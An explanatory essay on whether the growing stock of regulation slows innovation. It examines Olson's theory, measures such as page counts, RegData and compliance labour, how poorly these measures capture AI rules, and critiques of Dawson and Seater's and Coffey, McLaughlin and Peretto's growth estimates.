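# Does accumulated regulation slow innovation, and what would that mean for AI rules?

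## The claim that accumulated regulation slows innovation

Regulations are binding rules that government agencies write to carry out laws, such as limits on factory emissions, tests that drug makers must run, and reports that banks must file. Regulatory accumulation is the growth in the total stock of these rules over time. Agencies add rules far more readily than they remove them, and many economists and politicians hold that the growing stock, as distinct from any single rule, slows innovation, meaning the arrival of new products, production methods and firms.

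The claim could be true even if none of the rules is bad on its own. Since 1993, Executive Order 12866 has required US agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and proceed only if the benefits justify the costs. Agencies apply that test to one rule at a time, so a rule could pass it and still do harm by adding to a large stock of existing rules.

Governments now act on this reasoning. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), that blamed an "ever-expanding morass" of federal rules for holding back growth and innovation, and told agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. In Britain, *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that rules build up because government faces constant pressure to regulate, while the cost falls on businesses, consumers and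 public services instead of on departments' own budgets. Kingman and Vadera think the combined weight of British rules is close to the point where it deadens innovation, if not past it, though they also hold that good regulation can promote innovation. The argument has also been applied to AI, as in a later Trump order, from autumn 2025, against "burdensome" state AI laws, which Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) discuss in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*.

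### How harmless rules could add up

The best-known theory of why rules pile up comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. He began by arguing, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that people who share an interest do not automatically act on it, since each can benefit while leaving the work to others. Small groups overcome this problem more easily than large ones because their members can see who is shirking. Steel producers therefore organise sooner than the far more numerous buyers of steel. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry on Olson, David Henderson explains that the producers then win limits on imports, everyone who uses steel pays more, and other industries notice the success and form their own lobbies.

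Olson extended the argument to whole economies in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Organising takes time, so a country that stays stable for decades accumulates more and more of these groups. Because they bargain slowly and have a stake in existing arrangements, they delay new technology and the movement of workers and capital to better uses. Olson called the result "institutional sclerosis", the idea in the book that drew most attention, according to Heckelman's *Explaining the rain*. Olson also concluded that the build-up of groups makes regulation more complex (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson*, 2021). On Olson's account, no single rule or handful of rules is to blame, as Goldschlag and Tabarrok explain in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (2018). They compare rules to pebbles tossed into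 a stream, each of which has a negligible effect on the flow, though enough of them will dam it.

Olson supported the theory with post-war Germany and Japan, which grew fast after defeat and occupation had broken up their old interest groups. Sweden also grew well, without any such rupture. Olson argued that Swedish unions and employers' associations covered so much of the economy that they would themselves have suffered from narrow, damaging demands. That may be right, but the theory can then explain fast growth both where interest groups are weak and where they are strong, which makes it hard to refute. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, rejected the premise and argued that such associations can help an economy. Olson's theory is also broader than the claim about regulation. His groups include unions and price-fixing cartels, so an old, stable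 country might slow down for Olson's reasons even if regulation caused little of the damage.

Other writers explain how rules can accumulate without pressure from lobbies. The journalist Ezra Klein, quoted on Marginal Revolution, describes officials considering parklets, small seating areas built over kerbside parking. The officials must think about fire safety, disabled access and lost revenue, which are all reasonable concerns, but the outcome pleases hardly anyone.

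Mandel and Carew (2013), in *Regulatory Improvement Commission*, give the most explicit account of how rules that are each defensible could together cost more than the sum of their individual costs. They describe three mechanisms. Rules can pile up, as with health apps that may have to satisfy privacy law, the drug regulator, the communications regulator and the public insurers. Rules can also interact, so that obeying one makes another more expensive to obey. And managers have limited attention, so past some point they put compliance ahead of new products, which Mandel and Carew call "behavioral overload". Overload can even defeat the purpose of a safety code, because workers lose track of the important rules among the unimportant ones.

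In their example, two rules cost $10 million each, and an agency adding them up would report $20 million. If the interaction between them costs another $10 million, the true figure is $30 million. A larger, invented example shows how every rule could pass its own cost-benefit test while the rules together cost more than they are worth. Suppose each rule brings benefits of $1.5 million a year and costs $1 million, and each pair of rules adds a further $10,000 in costs. Ten rules form 45 pairs, so interactions add only $450,000, and benefits of $15 million exceed total costs of $10.45 million. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, so interactions add $199 million to the $200 million in direct costs, and the total exceeds the $300 million in benefits.

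The result depends heavily on the assumption that every pair of rules interacts, and most pairs surely do not. A rule about aircraft seats does not change the cost of labelling pesticides, for example. Interactions can also save money, as when one set of records satisfies two agencies. Mandel and Carew treat the extra cost as automatic, which is too strong, because it arises only when obeying two rules together costs more than the sum of obeying each alone. One of their own examples does meet that condition: crash safety favours a heavier car and fuel economy a lighter one, so each standard raises the cost of meeting the other. Finding out how common such conflicts are would require evidence. The argument also does not lead directly to repeal. In testimony to the US Senate, Mandel (2015) said that deregulation as such is rarely the right answer, because consumers and workers rightly see rules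 as protection.

### How a rule can slow innovation or speed it up

Regulation can slow innovation most directly by raising firms' costs. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, says compliance uses up money that a firm could have invested and also lowers profits, which makes new investment less attractive. Much of the compliance cost is fixed, meaning it does not rise with the size of the firm. A $100,000 yearly audit takes 10 per cent of revenue at a firm with sales of $1 million but 0.01 per cent at a firm with sales of $1 billion. Such costs are a barrier to entry, which established firms may welcome and some lobby for.

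Rules also narrow what engineers may do. A technology standard, which prescribes particular equipment, excludes other methods, including ones not yet invented, whereas a limit on emissions leaves the choice of method open. Research can also become less productive if scientists spend part of each year on tests that only the regulator needs, or if the law bars the use of some of their discoveries.

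Regulation can also delay innovation. Prior approval, a requirement that an authority agree before a firm may build, sell or release a product, postpones the first revenue and adds the risk of refusal. Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what a rule requires, whether it will last or how officials will enforce it. When a firm cannot undo an investment, waiting for clear rules can be rational even if the eventual burden is light. Vinals Musquera and Brennen consider this the best-supported of the harms, and note that uncertainty can come from attacks on existing rules as well as from new ones.

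The same features of regulation can also encourage innovation. When a rule is clear and stable, firms know what to expect and have a reason to invest in meeting it. Goldschlag and Tabarrok note that hygiene rules may make diners more willing to try a small, unknown restaurant, which would help new restaurants open. Rules can also correct market failures. Firms do too little research when competitors can copy part of what they learn, and a standard that requires the whole industry to adopt better technology may lead every firm to do more.

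The business scholar Michael Porter went further in 1991, arguing that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive by pushing them to invent. Economists objected that firms would already have made any profitable improvement. Porter replied that firms do not always make optimal choices, and later theorists offered reasons, such as managers putting off investments that cost money now and pay off later. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) separates three claims that are often confused. The "weak" version is only that well-designed rules prompt some innovation. The "strong" version is that the gains often exceed the cost of compliance, and the "narrow" version is that flexible rules give better incentives than prescriptive ones. The weak version could be true even if accumulated rules slow innovation overall, because a pollution law can produce a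 burst of patents on filters while taking the engineers who designed them away from other work.

### What researchers measure

No statistic measures innovation directly, so economists usually use total factor productivity, output per combined unit of labour and capital, as a proxy for technical progress. When a safety rule makes a factory install a smoke filter, the filter counts as capital but the cleaner air doesn't count as output, because nobody buys or sells it, so measured productivity falls even if innovation hasn't slowed. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces, leaves out most of the benefits of safety rules for the same reason. Preventing an illness, for example, raises GDP only through effects such as fewer lost days of work. A rule could therefore be well worth having and still lower measured growth.

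Research and development (R&D) spending measures effort, not results, and can rise just because compliance work counts as research. Patents are closer to results, but firms in some industries patent nearly everything while those in others rarely patent. The startup rate counts new establishments in a year as a percentage of existing ones, but most new establishments invent nothing. Economists call the pace at which firms and jobs appear and disappear "dynamism". Goldschlag and Tabarrok caution that it could also be called churn, and that less churn might mean workers have found jobs that suit them.

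How long a loss lasts matters as much as its size. A level effect lowers output by a fixed proportion, while under a growth effect the proportional loss grows every year. The table shows both for an economy that starts with output of 100 and would grow by 2% a year without the rules. The level effect takes 2% off output in every year, and the growth effect cuts annual growth to 1.8%.

| Year | No effect | Level effect | Growth effect |
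|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 100.0 | 101.8 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 119.5 | 119.5 |
| 30 | 181.1 | 177.5 | 170.8 |
| 50 | 269.2 | 263.8 | 244.0 |

In the first year, the growth effect looks milder than the level effect. By year 10 the two are about equal, and by year 50 the growth effect has cost more than four times as much. Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto's much-quoted estimate that federal rules took 0.8 percentage points off annual US growth is a growth effect, which is why it leads to such large total losses.

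Many of the channels above would produce only a level effect, which lowers output without slowing its growth. A yearly audit, for example, takes roughly the same share of output each year. If every new product arrives two years late, the economy runs two years behind but grows just as fast. A growth effect requires something that keeps reducing the flow of new ideas, such as research that has become permanently less productive. A reduction in innovation is a lasting drag if it persists or grows after firms have adapted to a rule, unlike the one-time cost of rewriting procedures.

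### Telling cause from coincidence

US federal regulation grew over the same decades in which the startup rate fell. This correlation alone is weak evidence that regulation slows innovation, since population growth slowed and industries consolidated in those years too. Causation can also run in reverse, because legislators often regulate in response to trouble. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a large package of banking rules, after the financial crisis. A researcher who saw many new rules beside weak growth might blame the rules for a slump that had prompted them. Reverse causation can also hide harm from regulation, because fast-growing industries may attract regulators' attention, which would make heavy regulation look beneficial.

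Identification is the part of a study's design that separates the effect of regulation from these other possibilities. One common tool is fixed effects, which uses figures for many industries over many years, such as those in RegData, a dataset that counts binding words in federal rules by industry. A researcher removes each industry's average level and whatever was common to all industries in a given year, then tests whether innovation fell more in industries whose rules grew faster than the rest. This controls for permanent differences between industries, such as banking and restaurants, but not for changes peculiar to one industry, such as a new technology that prompts new rules. It also removes any harm that falls equally on every industry, so it could miss part of any economy-wide drag from accumulated regulation.

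An instrument is a variable that affects innovation only by changing the amount of regulation. Suppose a court orders an agency to issue an overdue rule for procedural reasons unrelated to how the industry is doing. A researcher can then estimate regulation's effect on innovation using only the changes in regulation that such orders explain. The weakness of this method is that no statistical test can fully confirm that the orders affect innovation only through regulation.

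A natural experiment compares firms that a rule covers with otherwise similar firms that it doesn't, such as firms in neighbouring states when only one has passed a law, or firms just above and below the number of employees at which a duty begins. These comparisons usually give the most believable estimates of cause, but only for one rule, in one place, over a few years. Estimates for an entire economy address accumulation itself but are much harder to trust. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found "conceptual and methodological hurdles" in such top-down work, according to The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019).

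## Measuring how much regulation there is

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much regulation is in force. Some count legal text, some estimate what firms spend on compliance, and others score countries from questionnaires. The choice affects a study's findings, because one measure can rise while another falls over the same years.

### Page counts

The Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules US federal agencies have in force, organized under 50 subject headings called titles. The Federal Register, a daily publication, carries new and proposed rules. Page counts therefore measure the stock of rules in the Code and the flow of rules in the Register.

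The Code grew from about 10,000 pages in 1950 to 185,984 in 2019, according to *Measurement Options for Regulatory Budgeting* (Jones and McLaughlin 2022). *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) gives the latest count as 190,627. Counting pages takes no judgement and anyone can repeat it, but the early figures are rough. Until 1969 the government did not revise the whole Code every year. Between full revisions it published supplements, which reprinted a section in full even if only one word had changed, so adding them to the Code counts some text twice. A larger weakness is that a page of definitions counts as much as a page of prohibitions.

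The Register's page count is a poor guide to the stock of regulation. It fell sharply in 2025 from a record the year before, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026). But McLaughlin (2026) calculated in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* that the Code lost only 0.57 per cent of its words under the new administration. Repeals also add pages to the Register, because agencies have to publish them.

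Dawson and Seater, two economists whose growth study Goldschlag and Tabarrok cite as an example of the page-count approach, cautioned that some rules exist only because firms have invented something, which is another problem for every measure of the stock of rules. When drones come on the market, for example, agencies write rules for them. The Code gets longer, but a furniture maker has no new duties, and the burden per product may be the same as before. Dawson and Seater noted that dividing the stock of rules by the number of products or firms would fit growth theory better. No such figures existed for their period, 1949 to 2005, so they accepted that their count somewhat overstates how fast the burden grew.

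### Counting restrictions

RegData counts binding words instead of pages and assigns them to industries. *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide* (McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program divides the Code into parts, which are blocks of rules on a single topic, such as water quality standards. The program then counts the terms "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" in each part. Since version 4.0 it has also counted duties in lists, which the older method missed when a single "must" introduced the whole list.

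A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort text, then estimates the probability that each part is relevant to each industry. Most of its examples are notices in the Federal Register in which agencies named the industries that a rule would affect. Finally, the program multiplies each part's restrictions by its relevance to an industry and adds up the results:

Industry restrictions = sum over all parts of (restrictions in the part × relevance of the part to the industry)

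Suppose a part contains 200 restrictions, and the classifier rates it 0.6 relevant to chemicals and 0.1 relevant to paper. The part adds 120 to the chemical industry's total and 20 to the paper industry's. A second part with 50 restrictions and a relevance of 0.9 to paper would add another 45, bringing paper's total to 65.

The 0.6 is the probability that the part concerns chemical makers at all. It does not mean that 120 of the 200 restrictions bind them. The right figure is probably closer to 200 if the part applies to them, and zero if it doesn't. These errors tend to cancel out over thousands of parts, provided the classifier's probabilities are accurate on average, but they matter more for a small industry that only a few parts affect.

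The method of matching text to industries has changed. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin's early version, described in *RegData*, searched each regulator's text for phrases such as "crop producers". Later versions used a statistical model based on how often words appeared, regardless of their order. Version 5.0 replaced that model with a large language model, and the industry figures changed so much that McLaughlin and colleagues warn researchers not to mix versions. Two studies of the same industry over the same years could therefore disagree because they used different versions.

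RegData's economy-wide total rose from about 835,000 restrictions in 1997 to more than a million in 2012, and to 1,321,041 in 2021. It had fallen only a few times in 53 years of data, so a drop of 5,606 in 2022 surprised McLaughlin and colleagues. They traced most of the drop to two actions by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which moved some of its requirements out of the Code and into outside documents that the Code cites. These actions changed only where the requirements were written down.

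### Does the count track the burden?

Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested an earlier version of RegData against facts a good measure should reflect. The count for the banking title climbed slowly through the 1990s and 2000s, then jumped shortly after the Dodd–Frank Act. Waste management scored more than ten times as high as courier services. Agencies with more restrictions generally had more staff and larger budgets, with exceptions such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which employs many people but regulates little. Industries with more restrictions employed more lawyers, though the correlation was low.

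Most of these checks show that RegData is a sensible measure of the volume of rules. They are weaker evidence that it measures burden, because a large law adds text and an agency that writes many rules needs staff, regardless of how much the rules cost to obey. Of these checks, the number of lawyers comes closest to what firms experience, and it is only weakly related to RegData.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) tested whether RegData moved differently in four industries where the law had changed abruptly than in similar industries that the change had not targeted. It did for hospitals after the 2010 health care reform, but not for credit card issuers after a 2009 law limited their fees, or for drug makers after the Food and Drug Administration tightened its manufacturing and safety requirements in 2008. RegData rose for oil and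 gas producers after Congress exempted them from several environmental rules in 2005. An exemption adds legal text, often with its own conditions, so loosening a rule can lengthen the Code.

In an earlier paper, *Measuring Regulation* (2019), Simkovic and Zhang found a similar problem with Dodd–Frank. RegData showed regulation rising more in finance than in real estate, as it should, but also rising dramatically for insurers, whom the act barely affected. They built a competing measure and chose the test cases themselves, so their results probably show RegData at its worst. Even so, the rise after the oil and gas deregulation is hard to explain away.

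In *The Trouble with Counting* (2018), the law professor Jodi Short calls studies that count rules irrational and empirically unsound. Her essay in The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* lists nine things that a count ignores. A rule requiring a mine operator to put the right address on a form counts the same as one requiring elaborate underground safety protocols. Many restrictions bind the government itself, such as a requirement to give firms a fair hearing. Exceptions and alternative ways to comply make a rule less burdensome, but their wording can add to the total. Some rules are conditions for a benefit that firms need not seek, such as an offshore oil lease. The question "Must I do X?" adds one to the count even when the answer is no. A rule that nobody enforces counts as much as one that inspectors check every month.

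How much these faults matter depends on how the measure is used. They are serious for a government that sets a target for cutting restrictions, because agencies can meet it by deleting dead text. McLaughlin gives a recent example from the US ocean and weather agency, which removed a part of the Code that only cross-referenced other rules. In research that compares each industry with its own past, errors that stay the same from year to year cancel out, but random errors pull the estimated effect of regulation towards zero and can hide real harm. The most damaging errors are those that change with regulation itself. For example, when deregulation adds text, a loosening can look like a tightening.

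McLaughlin, who co-created RegData, concedes in *Capturing the Administrative State, Word by Word* (2026) that one "must" can cost more than another, but argues that restrictions are "consistently observable, comparable over time" and a closer measure of burden than page counts. Jones and McLaughlin add that the alternatives cover too little. Agencies estimate costs for few rules, and the estimates depend on assumptions that other researchers cannot easily reproduce. When the first Trump administration told agencies to repeal two rules for each new one and measured the result in costs, the policy covered only about 1 per cent of rules a year.

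Comparability is an advantage for anyone who needs decades of figures on every industry, but it does not answer Short's main point, that the figures may not measure burden. McLaughlin has since moved closer to her view. In 2026 he argued that "one gauge is not enough" and proposed reading each new rule and classifying it by what it does. In a first attempt, he and Dariel Rozinsky classed 481 of 2,334 final rules as deregulatory. Of those 481, 128 only delayed a requirement, and 13 came with a dollar figure.

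Counts of formal regulations also leave out duties that governments write elsewhere. Jones and McLaughlin report that when the Canadian province of British Columbia counted all its requirements in 2001, 53 per cent were in guidance documents, 29 per cent in regulations and 17 per cent in statutes. In Manitoba, 80 per cent of requirements were in policies, forms and guidance.

### Measuring what firms spend

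Trebbi and colleagues measure regulation by what employees do rather than by legal text. They started with a US government database that breaks occupations down into 19,636 tasks. They searched the task descriptions for words such as "regulation" and "statute", removed false matches by hand (computer "codes", for instance) and kept 829 tasks. From these they estimated how much of each occupation's work is compliance. The estimate for compliance officers is 34.3 per cent, because they also do other work. They then applied these shares to wages in a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate the percentage of a firm's wage bill that goes on compliance. Simkovic and Zhang illustrate the arithmetic with an industry that employs two people, one at $20 an hour who does no compliance work and one at $40 who spends a quarter of the time on it. Compliance takes $10 of every $60 in wages, or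 17 per cent.

Between 2002 and 2014 the average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wage bill on compliance by the narrowest definition and 3.33 per cent by the broadest, which includes tax compliance. Estimates of total spending in 2014 range from $79 billion to $239 billion, or $289 billion with equipment, so the figure is uncertain by a factor of more than three even within one method.

Compliance spending shrank relative to GDP but rose relative to wages. It grew by about 1 per cent a year after inflation, roughly half as fast as the economy but faster than the total wage bill, so its share of the wage bill rose from 1.49 to 1.59 per cent. In Simkovic and Zhang's earlier version, which counted only occupations that do a great deal of compliance work, the share rose much faster, from 0.19 per cent in 2002 to 0.30 per cent in 2016. Compliance specialists may have become more common even though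 the total burden changed little.

By this measure, compliance took the largest share of wages at firms with about 500 employees. Their share was 47 per cent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than that of the largest, which complicates the idea that regulation weighs most on small firms. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small firms, and the fall beyond 500 employees to large firms being able to give the work to specialists. Their data cover only existing firms, so they leave out any company that someone decided not to start because of the cost of compliance.

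Because the measure is based on firms' own staffing, it covers federal, state and local rules, and falls when firms need fewer people for compliance. It moved in the expected direction in all four test cases. It leaves out work done by outside lawyers and consultants, the cost of buildings, and profits lost on projects that regulation discouraged. Simkovic and Zhang note that it may also miss bans, licensing requirements and rules that force firms to buy equipment. A ban may require no compliance staff because the firm closes the business.

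Kalmenovitz (2023), in *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure*, measures regulation by the paperwork it requires. US agencies must estimate how many hours people spend on each form they impose. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimates that companies spend 14.2 million hours a year on the annual report it requires. Kalmenovitz collected these estimates for 1980 to 2020 and found that federal paperwork took up 3.2 per cent of US working hours in an average year. To work out which rules apply to which company, he compared the wording of each rule with the company's annual report. For Boeing, aviation safety rules matched closely and rules on derivatives trading did not. He then used a machine-learning model trained on such clear cases to classify the remaining rules.

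Paperwork hours declined from August 2016 and by December 2020 were back at their September 2008 level. RegData's total fell in only one of the years from 2017 to 2020, so the two measures mostly moved in opposite directions. Paperwork also tends to rise when the economy weakens, so studies that use it risk reverse causation. The hours are agencies' forecasts, and nobody checks them afterwards against the time firms actually spent.

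The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* puts the 3.2 per cent of hours next to an estimate of about 3 per cent of wages. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the paperwork-hours figure covers only federal forms and includes time households spend on their tax returns, while the wage figure covers every level of government but only firms' employees.

Both are far below the best-known total. Reason's *Federal Regulatory Compliance Costs $2 Trillion Annually* (2026) quotes an estimate of at least $2.153 trillion a year from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. That figure includes wider economic effects as well as compliance. Much of it comes from older estimates adjusted for inflation, and it hardly changed from the year before because about $15 billion of reported savings offset that adjustment. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation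 on Business* cites other totals of $700 billion, from some scholars, and about $300 billion, from the White House office that reviews regulations.

### Scoring countries

International bodies score countries on particular kinds of rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, built an index from about 1,300 questions to governments. Most are yes-or-no questions, and OECD staff convert the answers into scores and average them. The original index covered job protection and competition in product markets but left out environmental and workplace safety rules. It also included state ownership of companies, which is not regulation.

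A narrower OECD index, for seven industries such as electricity, telecommunications and rail, fell by 66 per cent between 1978 and 1998, while the US Code grew by 47 per cent. Both can be right because governments were removing controls on prices and entry in those industries while writing more rules of other kinds. Even in the Code, the titles on transport got slightly shorter.

The World Bank's Doing Business scores measured how hard it is to start a firm, enforce a contract or pay taxes. Goldschlag and Tabarrok note that the US scores barely changed between 2004 and 2016 and were close to the best in the world on most measures. Setting up a simple firm cost 0.5 per cent of average annual income in the United States and 4.6 times average annual income in the Dominican Republic. Indexes like these are good for distinguishing countries that differ greatly, but they are little help in measuring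 a slow build-up of industry rules in a country where registering a company was already cheap.

### Measuring AI rules

None of these measures suits AI rules well. The gaps are easier to see with two hypothetical rules: a state law that requires AI developers to publish a safety report every year, and a federal rule that bars them from releasing a model until an agency approves it.

| Measure | State law on yearly safety reports | Federal approval before release |
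|---|---|---|
| Pages of the federal Code | No change | A few more pages |
| RegData, federal version | No change | A few more restrictions, spread across software and related industries |
| Compliance labour | Wages of staff who write the reports | Wages of staff who prepare applications, but not the cost of waiting |
| Federal paperwork hours | No change | Estimated hours spent on the application |
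| OECD-style index | Changes only if the questionnaire asks about such reports | Changes only if the questionnaire asks about approval |

RegData also has state versions, which could include the reporting law. But they would count each "must" in it the same as a "must" in a law requiring approval, although an approval requirement could delay a product by months. Industry averages would also be a poor guide to the few companies that train the most capable models, because those companies share their industry categories with thousands of ordinary software firms.

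For reporting and audit duties, compliance labour inside individual firms is the best of these measures, because it works whichever government wrote the rule and shows whether the cost fades once firms have adapted. Researchers would need new task descriptions, since a description of testing a model for dangerous abilities may not mention regulation. They would also have to separate work that the law requires from safety testing that a company would do anyway. For approval rules, measuring compliance wages would leave out the largest cost. It would be more useful to measure how long finished models wait for release and how many projects developers abandon, but none of the existing datasets record either.

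## Studies of economy-wide growth

The largest estimates of the cost of accumulated regulation come from studies that relate the total stock of federal rules to US economic growth. Presidents' economic advisers quote these estimates. The method's weakness is that nobody can observe how the economy would have grown with fewer rules. Economists have to model that alternative, and the results depend heavily on how they build the model.

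### A single series from 1949

John Dawson and John Seater, two economists in North Carolina, made the most dramatic estimate. Dawson and Seater (2008), in *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, measured regulation by the page count of the Code of Federal Regulations, which rose from 19,335 in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They treated output as a rising trend with fluctuations around it, and let the page count affect both. In simplified form, their equation is:

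log of output = constant + (basic trend + a × pages + b × pages²) × years elapsed + c × log of pages + tax terms + error

The equation can also include the page count from a year or more earlier. Because the page count is part of the term that multiplies time, extra pages can change how fast output grows as well as its level. After estimating the coefficients, Dawson and Seater recalculated output with the page count held at its 1949 value, and took the gap between that result and actual output as the cost of the added rules.

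The final version, published in the *Journal of Economic Growth* in 2013, put the loss at about 2 percentage points of growth a year. By that estimate, GDP in 2011 would have been $53.9 trillion instead of $15.1 trillion without the added rules. Think tanks soon repeated the result, including the John Locke Foundation in *How big is big?*. Reason's *Federal Regulations Have Made You 75 Percent Poorer* calculated that median household income would have been $330,000 instead of $53,000.

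An economy that grows 2 percentage points faster for 56 years ends up about three times as large, since 1.02 to the power of 56 is 3.03. Dawson and Seater estimate a larger gap, with actual output in 2005 at 28 per cent of what it would have been, which makes the hypothetical economy 3.6 times the size of the real one.

It is hard to believe that freezing federal rules in 1949 could have added two percentage points a year to growth. Real growth averaged 3.2 per cent a year between 1949 and 2011, so the economy would have had to grow by about 5.2 per cent. Reason compares this with the 4.5 per cent of 1870 to 1900, before Washington regulated much. But the population doubled in those 30 years, whereas it took 56 years to double after 1949. Growth per head was roughly 2.2 per cent a year in the late nineteenth century, and would have been about 4 per cent with the rules frozen. Incomes would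 thus have grown nearly twice as fast under the rules of 1949, which already included those of the New Deal, as they did when there were hardly any federal rules. South Korea and Taiwan sustained such rates for decades by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed, but the United States would have had to invent the technology itself.

Reason pointed out to the two economists that other rich countries grew at about the same pace as the United States, so either they all adopted similarly harmful rules or the harm is smaller than 2 points. Dawson replied that the effect of regulation in each country can't be inferred from similar growth rates, and cited studies that found damage from European rules. Both economists also defended the size of their estimate by comparing it with a 2004 World Bank study, in which a 34 per cent rise in an index of regulation lowered growth per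 head by 0.4 points. Their own 2 points came from a 600 per cent rise in pages, so their effect was smaller relative to the increase in regulation. But an index and a page count are different units, and scaling the World Bank result up to 600 per cent would imply an implausible loss of about 7 points a year, more than twice the growth the US economy actually achieved.

### How far the estimate moved

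The published figure came after many revisions. Dawson and Seater (2005), in *Regulation and the Macroeconomy*, had put the loss at only a tenth of output, or about $1 trillion a year. The last column of the table shows actual output at the end of each period as a share of the model's estimate of output without the added rules.

| Version | Years covered | Growth lost per year | Actual output as a share of modelled output |
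|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 draft | 1949–1999 | about 0.2 points (implied) | about 90% |
| 2008 draft | 1949–2005 | about 1 point | about 56% |
| 2013 article | 1949–2005 | about 2 points | 28% |
| Dawson's update | 1949–2016 | 1.4 points | about 40% (implied) |

The 2008 draft and the 2013 article used the same years and page counts, but the estimated loss doubled. The change must therefore have come from the modelling or from revisions to the economic data. In 2008 Dawson and Seater were reassured that their estimate of 1 point fell in the middle of the range found by studies comparing countries. In 2013 they claimed the same agreement for an estimate twice as large, so that check can't be a demanding one.

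The equation also treats time oddly. It multiplies the bracket by the number of years since the data began, so a change in the page count affects output as if it had applied throughout. Suppose that every 10,000 pages lower trend growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, and that agencies add 10,000 pages in year 50. The equation then lowers output by about 5 per cent almost at once, which is 50 years' worth of lost growth. The same pages added in year 1 would lower output by only 0.1 per cent that year. Other terms may offset part of this, but the equation still inflates the late-period losses, which produce the estimate of trillions.

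### Trends, oil and over-fitting

Real GDP and the federal rulebook both grew about sevenfold between 1949 and 2005, according to the Cato Institute's *Slow Motion Collapse*. Any two series that drift upwards for half a century tend to look related, whether or not one affects the other. Statisticians trust such an apparent link only if the series are cointegrated, meaning that they return to a stable long-run relationship after a disturbance. Dawson and Seater assumed cointegration. Dawson (2020) explains in *Regulation and Productivity Growth* that the available tests for it either have little power or do not fit the theory. That may be a fair reason not to run them, but Dawson and Seater's estimate still depends on an untested assumption.

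The 2005 draft used Granger tests to examine the direction of influence. These tests check whether past values of one series improve a forecast of another, beyond what the second series' own past values can do. Past page counts helped to forecast output, productivity and investment, while none of these helped to forecast page counts. This counts against the simplest kind of reverse causation, in which a weak economy leads to new rules a year or two later. With four years of past data, however, the capital stock helped to forecast page counts but not the reverse, and with six years neither helped to forecast the other.

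A Granger test cannot rule out a third factor that drives both series, and oil prices are an obvious candidate for the 1970s. Dawson and Seater borrowed their approach from James Hamilton, who used the same kind of test in 1983 to argue that oil prices played a major role in fluctuations in US output. Dawson and Seater's growth equation includes regulation and taxes but not oil. If the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 slowed the economy while Congress and the agencies were writing environmental and workplace safety rules, the estimated effect of regulation could include the damage from oil.

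Over-fitting is a further problem, because an equation with enough adjustable coefficients can match the fluctuations in a short data series without capturing any cause. Dawson and Seater searched among versions with up to 46 coefficients, and their preferred equation for productivity had 23, fitted to 57 yearly observations. Dawson acknowledged the risk and extended the data to 2016 partly to reduce it. His new equation had 15 coefficients, fitted to 68 observations.

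Adding 11 years of data roughly halved the estimated effect on total factor productivity, from 1.95 points a year to 1 point. In the original estimate, the harm from regulation eased during the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, when rules were multiplying, even though the two economists had offered regulation as an explanation for that slowdown. In the new estimate, the harm grew rapidly in those years, which fits their explanation much better. Because the pattern reversed when the series grew by one-fifth, the original result was not secure, and another decade of data might reverse it again.

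Dawson also found that productivity slowed again from the early 2000s, and suggested that regulation might be partly responsible. By 2016, however, growth in the page count was close to its historical low. To explain this, he turned to the idea that rules compound one another, so that the burden keeps growing even after rule-making slows, but he conceded that his model may not capture such an effect. If fast growth in rules explains one slowdown and slow growth in rules explains another, it is hard to see what pattern would count against the theory.

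The 1.4-point figure comes from a separate update in which Dawson estimated the effect on output rather than productivity. It still implies that the economy of 2016 would have been about two and a half times as large without the added rules. Because the equation includes the square of the page count, it also implies that growth will eventually turn negative if the rulebook keeps growing. Dawson and Seater recognized this, and Reason quotes their answer that in the long run it would "not be tolerated by society".

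### Twenty-two industries

Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto tried to improve on earlier work in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, released as a working paper in 2016 and published in the *Review of Economic Dynamics* in 2020. They used RegData's restriction counts instead of page counts, and data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 instead of one national series. Rules grew faster in some industries than in others, which gave them variation that a single series lacks.

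They derived their equations from a theory of growth on which Peretto had worked for years. In theories of this kind, firms invest in knowledge that makes them more productive, and new firms enter for as long as they can expect to cover their costs. Coffey and colleagues let regulation act at three points:

- the fixed cost of operating, where a rise leaves room for fewer firms in the industry;
- the productivity of labour and materials;
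- knowledge creation, meaning how much a firm learns from each dollar it invests.

Rules that affect knowledge creation are the most likely to cause a growth effect, because each year's discoveries build on those of earlier years. If fixed costs drive out some firms, the survivors are larger, and a larger firm may invest more because it can apply the benefit to more sales. In theory, therefore, regulation could either raise or lower investment.

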